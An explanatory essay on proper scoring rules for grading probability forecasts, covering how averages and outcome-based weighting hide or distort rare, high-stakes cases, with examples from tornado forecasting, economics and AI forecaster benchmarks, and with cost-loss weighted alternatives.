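# Scoring AI Judgment When Rare, High-Stakes Cases Matter Most

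## How scoring rules work and why averages hide rare cases

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. A person or machine states how likely something is, and once the outcome is known, the formula computes a score from the forecast and the outcome. Meteorologists came up with the idea to check weather forecasts, economists borrowed it to get people to report their beliefs honestly, and AI developers now use it to test the judgment of their systems and sometimes to train them.

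Evaluators usually average each system's score over many cases and prefer the system with the better average. This is sensible when the cases matter about equally. It can mislead when a system's value depends on a handful of cases, as with a flood model on the day of a record flood or a triage model assessing the one patient in a thousand whose headache is a stroke. If the triage model gets that patient wrong, its average barely changes. Some methods give these cases more weight without encouraging false alarms, but they build on a few standard scores that have their own quirks when events are rare.

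### Scores that make honesty pay

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no event is a single number, such as a 70% chance of rain. A forecast for a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, is a distribution that gives a probability for every range the quantity might fall in. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score as a penalty, so lower is better. Some influential earlier work and some forecasting platforms treat higher scores as better. Lower is better for every score below, except where a source reports numbers for which higher is better.

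Many reasonable-looking formulas fail to reward honest forecasts. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives an example in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who truthfully answers 1/6 can expect a score of 1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6, or about 0.72. Answering 5% raises the expected score to 0.80, and answering 0% raises it further, so the formula rewards exaggeration.

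A *proper* scoring rule removes that temptation, because a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by stating q. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other answer gets a worse expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it is

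$$\text{Brier}(p,y) = (p-y)^2$$

A 70% forecast of rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The proof that the score is strictly proper takes two lines. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster has no control over the second term. The first is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, which is the squared distance from the true probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary forecasters of an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40, a gap of 0.4 squared. Yet both have the same expected accuracy of 60%, because accuracy is just the share of cases in which the forecast lands on the right side of 50%. Accuracy is proper, as Dimitriadis,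 Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, but not strictly proper. This is a serious defect for rare events, because forecasts of 1% and 40% both count as "no".

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

$$\text{Log}(p,y) = -\log p \ \text{ if } y=1, \qquad -\log(1-p) \ \text{ if } y=0$$

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and much harsher on confident mistakes. With natural logarithms and the sign reversed to match the convention here, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% lowers the penalty by 0.009 if the event happens and raises it by 2.3 if it doesn't, according to Metaculus.

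The Brier and log scores penalize errors very differently at small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster gives it 0.01%. Anyone relying on that forecast would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. Compared with a correct forecast, the error raises the expected Brier score by only 1%, from 0.0099 to about 0.0100, but raises the expected log score by about 65%, from 0.056 to 0.092.

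The log score looks like the natural choice for rare events, but a single forecast can make its average infinite. This happens when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then occurs. Dimitriadis and colleagues give a real example. On solar flares in 2016 and 2017, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite mean log score. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, objected that the log score treats wrongly ruling out something very improbable as "an unforgivable sin". Whether that is a flaw presumably depends on what the improbable thing is. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so its forecasters can't give a one-in-a-million risk a lower probability than a one-in-a-thousand risk.

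For quantities, the most common score in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx$$

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at or below x, and the second term is 1 if the actual outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the quantity be at or below x?", and the integral adds up those scores over every possible x.

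Suppose a forecast gives even chances to 10 mm and 30 mm of rain, and 20 mm falls. Thresholds below 10 mm and above 30 mm add nothing to the CRPS, because the forecast put all the probability on the correct side of them. At each threshold in between, the forecast probability was 50%, so the Brier score is 0.25, which adds up to 5 mm over the 20 mm span. If 60 mm falls instead, the Brier score is 1 at each threshold from 30 to 60 mm, because the forecast gave those amounts no probability, and the total is 35 mm. The CRPS therefore grows with the distance of a miss, while the log score depends only on the probability density at the outcome.

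### Calibration and discrimination

A mean score combines two qualities of a forecaster, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but has no discrimination. If the forecaster instead says 2% before every dry day and 3% before every wet one, the forecasts discriminate perfectly but are very poorly calibrated.

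Waghmare and Ziegel express the expected value of any proper score as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. For the Brier score, that last term is b(1 − b), where b is the event's overall frequency, or base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate gets this same score.

When events are rare, a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, where forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming Pope. A forecaster who says 1% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does become Pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecast is clearly better,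 but it looks badly calibrated because one of the five 10% forecasts came true, which is 20%, and none of the 0.5% forecasts did.

Proper scores correctly rank the informed forecaster higher in this case. The mean Brier score falls from 0.0099 for the uninformed forecaster to about 0.0085 for the informed one, and the mean log score falls from 0.056 to 0.032. But the Brier scores differ only in the third decimal place, so a reader skimming a results table could easily take them for a tie.

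### Finley's tornadoes

The trouble with averages and rare events is older than any of these formulas. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, Finley had predicted twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story and pools the results:

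| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted the share of correct forecasts, which was 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2%. That person would have made 51 errors, compared with Finley's 95.

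Finley's forecasts still discriminated well between occasions with and without tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and under 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts, against a base rate of 1.8%. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed measuring this discrimination as the share of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm. Finley scores 0.55 − 0.03, or 0.52, while always saying "no tornado" scores zero.

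Part of Finley's problem was having to say yes or no. Suppose each "tornado" had instead been a 28% forecast and each "no tornado" a 0.9% forecast. (These percentages use hindsight, so they make him look slightly better.) His mean Brier score would then be 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 from always forecasting the base rate. Treated as predictions of 100% and 0%, the same forecasts score 0.034.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle instead blamed "averaging the percentages of verification of heterogeneous classes of predictions". His diagnosis still holds. Even after the generous recoding, all of Finley's skill amounts to less than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those forecasts are averaged into a larger test with other kinds of question, the skill becomes too small to notice.

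### Fifty coin tosses and fifty rare events

Paleka and colleagues calculate the scores for such a mixture, using a test of 100 questions. Fifty are coin tosses, with a base rate of 50%, and fifty concern rare events, with a base rate of 5%. Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.25 on the coin tosses and 0.0475 on the rare events, for a mean of about 0.149.

A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin tosses scores zero on the rare half and 0.25 on the other, for a mean of 0.125. A second forecaster has no insight into the rare events but enough skill on the coin tosses to lower that half's score from 0.25 to 0.15, for a mean of about 0.099. The lower mean ranks higher, so a company choosing between them on average score would turn down the forecaster who can foresee every disaster.

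For a calibrated forecaster, a score of 0.15 corresponds to sorting the coin tosses into a group at about 82% and a group at about 18%, which is quite good. But the second forecaster needs only 72% and 28% to match the gain from perfect foresight on the rare half. Paleka and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that no skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. With equal numbers of each kind of question, that is true only when the rare events have a base rate b below about 1%. At 5% it is false, because telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 per question. Their underlying point still holds, because the most that anyone can gain on a rare question is b(1 − b), which shrinks almost in proportion to the event's frequency, however terrible the event.

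Switching to the log score helps, but not enough. If the second forecaster is the calibrated 82/18 one, the mean log scores are about 0.347 for the forecaster with perfect foresight about rare events and 0.338 for the one with none, so the gap nearly closes but the order stays the same. The CRPS has a similar weakness because it is made of Brier scores. A threshold that rainfall exceeds every other day adds to the score constantly, while one that it exceeds once in fifty years adds next to nothing on almost every day.

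Most current claims about AI forecasters rest on averages. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the noise. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute also found parity on its own benchmark. These results are impressive, but a tie on average could still hide a large gap, in either direction, on the rare questions.

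The mix of questions also has a lot of influence on the average score. When Yang and colleagues scored 23 language models on 1,367 events in 2025, 76% of the events came from sports. The performance patterns held when they reweighted the topics, but that doesn't show how the models would do if questions were weighted by their stakes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, names as an open problem how far AI's success on traditional questions carries over to other kinds.

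Grading forecasters only on disasters keeps ordinary cases from hiding the rare ones, but it also makes always predicting disaster a good strategy. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

### Two ways a rare case can matter

Before choosing a better fix, a test designer has to decide why the rare cases matter. They can matter for two quite different reasons, and Finley's contemporaries had noticed both, according to Murphy's history.

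A miss can do more harm than a false alarm, even when the event is a plain yes or no. Nichols argued in 1890 that the wisdom of a warning depends on the importance of the event as well as its likelihood, so a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction might well justify a tornado warning. A designer who can say roughly how much worse a miss is can work out a decision threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. A stroke clinic can do this, at least approximately, and so can an operator who knows what an hour of unnecessary shutdown and a burst pipe would each cost.

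The other is size. Clayton complained in 1889 that Gilbert's measure ignored the size of errors when a phenomenon has several degrees of intensity. A river that tops its levee by ten centimetres and one that tops it by three metres both count as a flood. When losses have no clear upper limit, as with flood damage or pandemic deaths, this can be most of the problem. Suppose nine floods do 1 million dollars of damage each and a tenth does 500 million. A model that predicts the nine and misses the tenth has caught 90% of the floods but less than 2% of the damage. Setting the penalty for a miss in advance doesn't help much, because the damage depends on which flood comes. The forecast has to cover how bad things could get as well as whether they will happen, and the scoring rule has to cover both.

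## Which weights keep truthful reporting the best strategy

Giving cases more weight when they end in disaster encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of disaster, because doing so improves their expected score. An evaluator might add this weight by multiplying the score by 99 whenever a disaster happens, or by dropping the uneventful cases and grading only the rest. Forecasters have this incentive whether rare cases matter because misses do great harm or because losses vary in size.

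### Why weighting by outcome rewards exaggeration

Suppose an evaluator takes a proper score S₀ and multiplies it by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y:

$$S(F,y) = w(y)\,S_0(F,y)$$

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that this destroys propriety unless every outcome has the same weight. If the outcome's true probability density is g, the best density to report is

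$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

This is the truth multiplied by the weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one rearrangement of the expected penalty:

$$\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy = W \int f(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy$$

Here W is the denominator of the previous formula, and the forecaster can't change it. The rest is the ordinary expected score if outcomes followed f instead of g. Because S₀ is proper, the best report in that case is f.

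For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, a weight of w₁ if it happens and w₀ if it doesn't, the best report is

$$p^* = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}$$

If disaster has a 1% chance and a weight of 99, and everything else has a weight of 1, the forecast with the lowest expected weighted penalty is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.99), or 50%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who truthfully says 1% has an expected weighted penalty of 0.97, and one who says 50% has about half that. The weights multiply the odds by 99 whatever the true risk is, so a 0.1% risk becomes a 9% forecast and a 10% risk becomes 92%.

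The extreme version is an outcome-restricted score, which grades only the cases where the disaster occurred, giving them a weight of one and all other cases a weight of zero. (Lerch and colleagues note that deleting the other cases changes the scale of the average but not the ranking.) The best report is now 100% for any risk above zero. An evaluator who knew about the 99-to-1 weights could work backwards from a report of 50% to a risk of 1%, but can't recover the risk from a report of 100%, because every risk above zero produces the same report.

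Single-number forecasts have the same problem. Squared error normally rewards reporting the mean of the possible outcomes. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that if the evaluator keeps only outcomes above some threshold, the best report becomes the mean of those outcomes. For example, a river forecaster scored only on days when the river floods would do best by predicting a flood every day.

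### The extremist forecaster

Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation to show how badly this can distort a ranking. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster knows in advance, and noise, which nobody knows. Together they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and describes the remaining uncertainty correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster doesn't know the signal and always reports the overall distribution. The "extremist" knows the signal too, but adds 2.5 to every forecast. These are their mean scores over 10,000 outcomes, and over the top 5% alone:

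| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist does by far the worst across all cases, with ten times the squared error of the perfect forecaster, but does best on the top 5%. The same reversal occurs with the log score.

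This happens because very high outcomes usually owe a lot to luck. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, but the signals behind them average only about 0.7, so the perfect forecasts for these cases are about 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts average 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high, so the extremist wins. The restricted score leaves out the other 95% of cases, where adding 2.5 makes the forecasts much worse.

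This works only because the outcomes are hard to predict. With little noise, the perfect forecaster would foresee most of the high outcomes, and the extremist would overshoot them. For squared error, the simulation's formulas imply that the extremist outscores the perfect forecaster once noise makes up about 61% of the variance. An exaggerator who added less than 2.5 could do so at lower levels of noise. The yes-or-no formula behaves similarly. Someone who is certain that a disaster will or won't happen gains nothing by shading the forecast, but someone who sees a 1% risk has plenty of room to exaggerate it. Unfortunately, the disasters that people most want to forecast tend to be hard to predict. Lerch and colleagues name recessions and earthquakes as likely problem cases.

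They also found a reversal in real data, using four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, the model with the best CRPS and log score for both series, at both one and four quarters ahead, was one that predicted each series from its own past and let its parameters and volatility drift over time. They then kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the data in each case. For growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters did best on both scores at both horizons. For inflation, a fixed-parameter model that forecast several economic series jointly did best in three of those four comparisons. Strangely, all four models also seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead.

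A tenth of that period is only about eleven quarters, and some of the differences in score are tiny. For growth one quarter ahead, the new winner's CRPS was 0.654 and the original winner's was 0.659. Chance could easily have contributed, so the study is better as an illustration than as proof. But when Lerch and colleagues used a proper score that emphasized the same bad quarters, the original winner came first or tied for first every time.

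### Success as a sign of poor judgment

Reputations often depend on something like an outcome-restricted score. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers profiled the economists who had predicted it, and few people asked what else those economists had predicted. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a formal model and found consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. In the survey, forecasters who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

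Christina Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a striking piece of evidence predict them more often and are occasionally right. An article from Warwick Business School, *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

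Suppose, for example, that 10 out of 100 economists predict a crash every year, and each of the other 90 has a 5% chance of predicting one in the year before it happens. After a crash, about 14 or 15 economists can say they predicted it, and 10 of them are the ones who predict a crash every year.

Denrell's conclusion in the Warwick article that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all seems too strong. An economist who has made one crash prediction in thirty years, and was right, has given decent evidence of skill. How much a correct prediction shows about skill depends on how many false alarms came with it, and people who look only at crashes miss the false alarms.

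### What a weight may depend on

Truthful reporting remains the best strategy if the weights depend only on things that were settled, and known to the forecaster, before the forecast, such as the stakes of a case or the kind of question. A score such as the CRPS can also give some thresholds more weight than others without changing this. Weights that depend on the outcome, or on the forecaster's own report, can reward misreporting.

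Weights fixed in advance keep truthful reporting the best strategy because each one is a constant for its case. Multiplying a penalty by 20 makes it larger but doesn't change which report makes it smallest. A larger weight does give a forecaster with limited time a reason to spend more of it on that case, as intended. According to *Weighted scoring rules*, the guide to the scoringrules software library, Savage argued similarly in 1971 that a score should encourage people to work hardest on what the questioner most wants to know.

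This can fix the problem with the mixed test that Paleka and colleagues described, in which fifty coin tosses outweighed perfect foresight about fifty rare events. If the designer counts each rare-event question a little more than twice (2.2 times is enough), the forecaster with foresight scores higher. The extra weight has to apply to every question in the rare category, including the 95% or so where nothing happens. The designer has to choose the size of the weight by judging the stakes, because theorems about honest reporting don't determine it.

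Even a weight set before the outcome is known can make a false report the best strategy if the forecaster doesn't know the weight. Suppose a triage model reads a nurse's notes and estimates each patient's chance of a stroke. Before anyone knows the diagnosis, a specialist examines the patients, and the evaluators give a weight of 10 to those the specialist grades as severe and 1 to the rest. The model doesn't see the grade. If the specialist grades 80% of the stroke patients and 5% of the others as severe, strokes have an average weight of 8.2 and other cases 1.45. When a patient's risk given the notes is 1%, the model's best report is then about 5%. Telling the model the grade solves the problem, because the weight is then a constant for each forecast and the model can use the grade to estimate the risk.

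#### Weights on thresholds

The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over many thresholds, so an evaluator who cares about floods can give more weight to the thresholds for high river levels. These weights apply every day, including dry days, so a forecaster who routinely predicts a flood gets a worse score whenever the river stays low. Each threshold still has its own proper score, and a sum of proper scores with fixed weights is also proper.

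Gneiting and Ranjan proposed this kind of threshold-weighted score to emphasize extremes without encouraging exaggeration. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, putting all the weight on thresholds of 1.64 and above gave the perfect forecaster a score of 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The score therefore penalized the extremist's exaggeration much more than the unconditional forecaster's ignorance.

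#### An exception for weights on outcomes

Holzmann and Klar found a way to weight outcomes while keeping truthful reporting the best strategy. The evaluator also applies the weights to the forecast before scoring it. In the 99-to-1 example, the evaluator converts a truthful 1% into 50%, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to report 50% instead.

This conditional score has a serious gap when ordinary outcomes have a weight of zero, because it then doesn't depend on the stated chance of a disaster, as the scoringrules guide explains. Two forecasters who agree on how deep a flood would be get the same score, even if one gives a flood a 1% chance and the other gives it 90%. If the forecast covers only whether a disaster will happen, every forecast gets the same score.

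#### Weights on the forecaster's own report

An evaluator who cares most about high-risk cases might decide to weight each case by the risk that the forecaster stated. With the Brier score, the penalty becomes

$$p\,(p-y)^2$$

A forecaster who answers 0% gets no penalty whether or not the disaster happens. Truthfully reporting a 30% risk brings an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.21, or 0.063, so the best strategy is to answer 0% every time.

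Dividing by the total weight, as in an ordinary weighted average, doesn't fix this. The forecaster can answer zero whenever the outcome is in doubt, so that the average covers only the easy cases. A cutoff has the same flaw. If only forecasts above 10% count, a forecaster can avoid a difficult case by saying 9%. An evaluator can instead weight cases by risk using a separate baseline forecast, as long as every forecaster sees it beforehand.

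### Sorting cases by forecast

Checking calibration also uses the forecaster's reports, since the evaluator groups cases by the probability the forecaster stated. This is sound because the reports only sort the cases and don't decide how much each one counts towards a score. It would become unsound if the evaluator rewarded performance in one group and ignored the others, since forecasters could then choose which cases fall in that group by changing their reports.

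Sorting cases by outcome, which many people find more natural than sorting by forecast, can make even a perfect forecaster look biased. Tichy (2023) shows this with a supermarket example in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. Suppose half the products sell one unit a day on average and half sell three, with the random variation typical of shop sales (a Poisson distribution). A perfect forecaster predicts each product's average. The forecasts then average 2.9 for products that happened to sell five units, which looks too low, and 1.2 for products that sold none, which looks too high. Both apparent biases come from the sorting. If the evaluator sorts by forecast instead, the products with a forecast of three sell three on average.

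Tichy's products with zero sales are a particularly clear case. Sales can't be negative, so any product with a chance of selling will look over-forecast on a day when nobody buys it. The opposite happens with disaster forecasts, because probabilities can't exceed 100% and any forecast short of certainty will look too low on the day of the disaster.

Sorting by forecast also exposes the extremist from the simulation. Whenever the extremist predicts 3, the outcomes average 0.5.

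### Incident reviews

Few organizations review their forecasts when nothing has gone wrong. Tichy describes a shop that runs out of strawberries at midday, and somebody then asks whether the forecast was any good. People who start a review this way are selecting cases by outcome, whether or not they intend to grade the forecaster.

An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's conviction, reducing his sentence to two years. Lerch and colleagues note that even state-of-the-art methods give low probabilities for earthquakes, although those methods improve a lot on the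 base rate. A low forecast before a deadly earthquake is therefore poor evidence of bad forecasting.

The same mistake could lead a company to choose the wrong AI monitor. Suppose a system fails on 10 days out of 1,000, and one monitor estimates a 1% chance of failure every day while another estimates 60%. In a review of only the ten failures, the first monitor has a mean Brier score of 0.98 and the second 0.16. Over all 1,000 days, the scores are 0.01 and 0.36. The second monitor scores better in the review even though it overstates the risk sixtyfold and, like the first, can't tell dangerous days from safe ones.

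An incident review can still establish what information was available, whether the forecaster ignored it and what to change. But to compare forecasters, reviewers also need the forecasts from quiet days. If there are too many quiet days to examine, they can use a random sample, provided that each sampled day is weighted by the number of days it represents.

### Questions chosen after the event

A test can have the same bias before anyone computes a score. Suppose a designer writes forecasting questions from old news reports. A report that a bank collapsed suggests the question "Will this bank collapse by March?", but a bank that survives an ordinary winter seldom makes the news. If a collapse is 20 times as likely as a survival to become a question, selection acts like a weight of 20. The best forecast on this test for a bank with a 2% chance of collapse is then 29%. An AI system that gives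 the truthful 2% will appear to underestimate the risk, while one that has adapted to the test will overestimate it in real use. The designer can avoid this by listing the banks before the winter and keeping all of them in the test.

Deadlines create a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose a designer has a hundred questions about whether various events will happen before 2030. By 2026, ten of the events have happened, and the other ninety questions are still open. If the designer includes only the questions that already have answers, every answer is yes. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, avoid this in their data by leaving out any question that might still have been open when they collected it.

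Their main finding is that the timing of rewards can produce outcome-dependent weights even when the evaluator keeps every question. On Metaculus, forecasters earn reputation points as soon as a question has an answer. If an event could happen at any time before a deadline, an early answer can only be yes, because a no has to wait for the deadline. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards therefore gives extra weight to yes and has a reason to overstate the event's probability.

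The records of 202 Metaculus forecasters fit this prediction. When forecasters gave an event a 25% probability, it happened 23.2% of the time if it had a scheduled date, such as an election result, but only 17.1% of the time if it could happen at any point before its deadline. The two sets of questions cover different topics and may attract different people, but the gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's two kinds of forecast. They infer impatience from this gap and don't measure it directly, so another reason for overrating unscheduled events could explain part of the gap.

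## Scoring yes-or-no judgments when a miss costs more than a false alarm

A designer who knows roughly what a miss and a false alarm cost can build those costs into a proper score. The usual starting point is the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Someone can take a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs C whatever happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

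$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold. If sandbags cost 1,000 dollars and prevent 50,000 dollars of flood damage, the threshold is 2%. (If the sandbags would stop only half the damage, L is the half they stop, and the threshold doubles.)

Suppose a pipe has a 1% chance of bursting, a precaution costs 1 and a burst costs 1,000, so the precaution is worth taking if the chance of a burst is above 0.1%. Forecaster A says 0.01% and forecaster B says 2%. Someone who relies on A skips the precaution and can expect to lose 10, while someone who relies on B takes it and pays 1. The table compares these costs with each forecaster's excess score, which is how much worse they can expect to score than someone who gives the true 1%.

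| | A says 0.01% | B says 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier score | 0.000098 | 0.000100 |
| Excess log score | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| Expected cost | 10 | 1 |

The Brier score penalizes the two errors almost equally and ranks A slightly ahead. The log score correctly ranks B ahead, but it still penalizes B for an error that costs the pipe's owner nothing, since an accurate forecast of 1% would have led to the same precaution.

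### A score for one decision threshold

To turn the costs into a score, compare each decision with what someone with perfect foresight would have done. A precaution against an event that never comes wastes C. Skipping the precaution before an event that does come wastes L − C, because even perfect foresight would have meant paying C. Dividing both by L and writing θ for C/L gives

$$S_\theta(p,y) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } p > \theta \text{ and } y = 0 \\ 1-\theta & \text{if } p \le \theta \text{ and } y = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

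*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this an elementary score. For the pipe, a false alarm scores 0.001 and a miss scores 0.999.

The score is proper. If the true probability is q, a forecast above θ has an expected score of (1 − q)θ, and a forecast below it has q(1 − θ). The first is smaller exactly when q is greater than θ, so forecasting q always gives the lowest expected score. But any other forecast on the same side of θ does just as well, so the score isn't strictly proper. The pipe's owner would do the same thing after a forecast of 2% as after one of 90%, and both forecasts get the same score.

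A penalty 999 times as large for a miss as for a false alarm does not reward exaggeration the way outcome weights can, because here the cutoff between "yes" and "no" moves with the penalties. Suppose an evaluator kept the usual 50% cutoff and set the penalties at 999 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. A forecaster who saw a 1% risk would then have to claim more than 50% to avoid an expected penalty of about 10. With the cutoff at 0.1%, a truthful forecast of 1% already counts as a warning.

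### Every proper score is a choice of thresholds

Few designers know the threshold exactly, and many forecasts serve people with different ones. The natural response is to add up elementary scores over many thresholds, with a weight w(θ) on each:

$$S(p,y) = \int_0^1 S_\theta(p,y)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from technical exceptions. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) explained that the weights show which trade-offs between misses and false alarms a score emphasizes. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

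The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, w(θ) = 2. When the event doesn't happen, each threshold below p adds θ, and the integral of 2θ from 0 to p is p². When it does happen, each threshold above p adds 1 − θ, and the total is (1 − p)². The weight for the log score is

$$w(\theta) = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

These weights explain the near-tie between A and B. A forecast of p when the truth is q changes decisions only at thresholds between p and q, so the excess expected score is

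$$\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)} |\theta - q|\,w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A's error affects thresholds from 0.01% to 1%, and B's affects thresholds from 1% to 2%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so only the width of each range matters, and the two are almost equally wide. Near zero, the log score gives about the same weight to each tenfold range, such as 0.01% to 0.1%. A's error spans two of these tenfold ranges, and B's spans less than a third of one.

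Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, proposes weighting each threshold by the chance of facing a decision there multiplied by the stakes of that decision, which are L in the cost-loss model. By this standard, the Brier score suits someone whose decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with similar stakes throughout, which does not describe disaster managers well.

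The log score isn't automatically right for rare, high-stakes cases either. In Levinstein's example, a homeowner would buy very different insurance if the risk of a house fire were 1% rather than 0.01%, but would ignore a risk of either one in a million or one in ten million. The log score gives equal weight to the tenfold ranges containing those last two numbers, so it counts a distinction that the homeowner never uses. Selten's objection to the log score therefore seems fair for a homeowner, but a regulator of nuclear plants has less reason to accept it, because the regulator does have to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million.

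#### The beta family

Buja and colleagues offer a flexible set of weights with two settings, α and β:

$$w(\theta) \propto \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. When both are positive, the weighted average threshold is α/(α + β). Increasing α and β in proportion concentrates the weight around this average, and in the limit only the elementary score at that threshold remains.

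For the pipe, α = 1 and β = 999 put the average at 0.1%. If the weights add up to one, the excess scores multiplied by the loss of 1,000 are about 8.1 for A and 0.00004 for B. These are close to the owner's actual excess costs of 9 and 0, and the score is still strictly proper.

The drawback is that it hardly penalizes errors at higher probabilities, such as saying 90% when the truth is 5%. That error wouldn't matter to the owner of the pipe, but a neighbour with a threshold of 20% would take a lot of needless precautions. Buja and colleagues recommend spreading the weight over a range of plausible thresholds, since people rarely know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For a threshold somewhere between 0.05% and 1%, I would be wary of any setting that gives almost no weight to either end of that range.

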